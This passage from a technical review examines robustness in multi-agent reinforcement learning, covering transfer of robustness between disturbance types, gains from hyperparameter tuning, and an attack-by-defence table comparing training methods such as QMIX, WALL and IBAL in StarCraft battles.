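The study's best-known conclusion is that robustness doesn't carry over between kinds of disturbance or between numbers of disturbed agents. A team that copes with action noise on all its agents may fail when one agent has noisy observations. The study based this conclusion on correlations between the policies' scores under different disturbances. Scores under two observation disturbances tended to rise and fall together, while scores under an observation disturbance and an action disturbance were less closely related.

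The statistics support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations, so the analysis apparently counted each pair twice. The comparison of one victim with all agents apparently used 144 correlations, although its twelve disturbances form only 66 pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between observation, action and environment disturbances would then still be significant at the 5% level, but the difference between one victim and all agents would not. The paper also calls the kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", although its tests show only that the correlations between them are lower.

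A more basic limitation is that none of these policies was trained against a disturbance. The correlations show that how well an ordinary team copes varies from one disturbance to another, but adversarial training might have broader effects. Li, Mao and colleagues cite two earlier methods as examples of robustness that did not transfer. EIR-MAPPO, which prepares teams for hostile actions, remained vulnerable to false observations. M3DDPG, which prepares agents for small changes in everyone's actions, failed when one agent's actions changed a lot.

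MADDPG also provides some indirect evidence. It explores by adding random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so the agents are trained with perturbed actions. They coped better than MAPPO and HAPPO agents with perturbed actions, but worse with perturbed observations. This is consistent with narrow transfer, although the algorithms differ in other ways too.

### Gains from hyperparameters alone

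Li, Mao and colleagues also found the best hyperparameters for each task. Compared with the default settings, these improved clean performance by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm.

Three changes helped on average: a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor, the Leaky ReLU activation function, and early stopping, which here means keeping the best version from training instead of the last. Three common techniques hurt on average: parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network; generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates how good an action was; and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets.

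These rules do not always hold. With MAPPO in a StarCraft battle of three marines a side, turning off parameter sharing lowered the score from 18.62 to 11.58. On a simulated four-legged robot whose legs are controlled by different agents, the same change raised the score from 12,256 to 17,261. In a regression on combined settings, Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE both had negative weights even though each helped on its own, so their benefits may not add up.

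The average gains are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same scores that they reported. If the scores of 34 equally good variants differed only by luck, the best would be about two standard deviations above the average. Early stopping has the same problem because it kept the version with the highest sum of clean performance, robustness and resilience, so the choice of policy depended partly on the test disturbances.

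The results for ERNIE suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the gains. The researchers trained new teams with ERNIE, using the settings that had worked best for ordinary teams. Compared with ERNIE at its default settings, clean performance improved by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. The new teams weren't used to choose the settings, although the tasks and disturbances were the same.

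This casts doubt on many claimed gains from special training methods. If tuning ordinary settings can improve robustness by a third, the adversary may contribute nothing to a new method's one-third gain over an untuned baseline. A fair comparison would train both the ordinary and robust methods with default and tuned settings, with equal effort spent tuning each. The study doesn't resolve this doubt for ERNIE because it compares tuned ERNIE with untuned ERNIE, not with a tuned ordinary team.

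Such comparisons are rare. Lee and colleagues used the standard QMIX settings for all their teams and tuned only the additional settings that IBAL introduces. They chose the number of attacked agents and the number of blanked inputs partly by testing teams with one unit disabled, and later reported some of IBAL's largest advantages in that same kind of test. Those advantages are much too large for tuning alone to be a likely explanation, but the test wasn't entirely independent of the tuning.

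### An attack-by-defence table

Testing every training method under every attack gives the most direct evidence of transfer. The table below, from the interaction-breaking study by Lee and colleagues, shows win rates in the battle with eight marines on each side. EGA is a varied set of attackers, each of which replaces one agent's actions, and ROMANCE is the method that trains against it. The random attack adds noise to one agent's observation at each step and sometimes forces an agent to take a random action.

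| Trained with | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (QMIX) | 92.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Random observations | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 74.0% | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Random actions | 97.6% | 84.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| FGSM | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 86.4% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| ATLA | 92.7% | 80.0% | 90.3% | 74.0% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
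| ERNIE | 96.9% | 84.4% | 90.7% | 83.4% | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| ROMANCE | 98.1% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% |
| WALL (Wolfpack) | 96.5% | 92.2% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| IBAL (interaction-breaking) | 99.3% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

The team trained against FGSM won 96.5% of games under that attack, the best result in the FGSM column. Its training also helped under EGA, which changes actions rather than observations. It won 86.4% of those games, compared with 70.8% for ordinary QMIX. Under Wolfpack it won 41.7%, more than QMIX but still fewer than half its games, and under the interaction-breaking attack it won only 10.4%. Testing this team only with FGSM, random noise and EGA would have missed these weaknesses.

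In the interaction-breaking column, the team trained with IBAL won 88.4% of its games, while every other team won between 6.2% and 15.6%. None of the earlier methods had prepared a team for losing sight of its teammates and losing control of some of its actions at the same time.

Transfer also depended on direction. In two comparisons, training against the more damaging attack helped against the less damaging one, but the reverse helped little. IBAL won 79.0% of its games under Wolfpack, almost as many as WALL, which was trained against that attack, while WALL won just 13.5% under the interaction-breaking attack. WALL also did better than ROMANCE under ROMANCE's own attack, but ROMANCE did badly under Wolfpack. IBAL trains with both false observations and changed actions, which may matter more than the strength of its attack.

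The table also shows how much researchers' own attacks can affect a ranking. Averaged over all six StarCraft maps and all six columns, IBAL's win rate is 13 points higher than WALL's. Without the interaction-breaking column, its lead is 1.1 points. Without the Wolfpack column as well, so that neither method benefits from its own attack, IBAL leads by 93.8% to 90.9%, and about half of that difference comes from the map with three marines a side. IBAL is therefore a good general defence on these maps, but most of its lead over WALL comes from the attack designed alongside it.

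The table includes ATLA as a training method but has no column for a learned observation adversary, so it can't show whether IBAL would withstand one. The researchers also didn't train new attackers against each finished team. As in the Wolfpack study, they only changed the attackers' random seeds.

### Missing teammates and new tasks

Training can also help against faults that involve no attacker. When Lee and colleagues disabled one of the eight marines, QMIX won 13.3% of games, the FGSM team 21.9%, WALL 25.4% and IBAL 87.0%. In the battle with ten mixed units a side, IBAL won 58.1% with two units disabled, compared with 27.1% for WALL and 1.0% for QMIX. These faults are fairly close to what IBAL is trained on, since an agent has to manage without help both when it can't see a teammate and when a teammate does nothing.

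Researchers usually train a new team for each task, so evidence from other tasks is easy to overstate. Lee and colleagues also used IBAL in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which several agents may have to stand beside a piece of food to collect it. With ten agents, teams trained with IBAL had a 95% success rate under the interaction-breaking attack, compared with 56% for QMIX. This shows that the training method works in a second game, but not that a team trained in one task stays robust in another.

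Few studies test the second kind of transfer. Bukharin and colleagues came close when they took traffic-light controllers trained on a small grid and tested them on larger networks, where ERNIE's results were mixed. For the three robots, a useful test would add a fourth landmark or rearrange the shelves, then repeat the attacks without retraining.

### Physical robots and vehicles

There is even less evidence from hardware, and the clearest example involves random noise. *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) describes three robot arms that work with a disk, whose position a camera estimates from QR codes. To prepare the simulated policies for errors in these estimates, the researchers trained them for 8,000 more episodes with noisy observations before using them on the real arms. They attribute an improvement over a single central controller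 partly to training each arm with independent noise.

That is a sensible way to prepare for camera error, but it provides little evidence about adversarial training, because the central controller differed from the separate arms in more than its noise and nobody attacked the sensors. MIR3's test on ten real robots is closer to the problem of hostile teammates, although MIR3 trains without an attacker.

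The main studies of learned observation adversaries for teams, by Han, He, Guo and Zhou and their colleagues, all used games or simulators, even for driving, so it remains unclear whether a team trained against such an adversary handles real sensor faults better than one trained with well-chosen random noise. An easy first step would be to record the real cameras' errors for a few days, replay them in the simulator and compare the two teams. The better team would still need testing on the actual floor, where a false reading can also change what the cameras record next.
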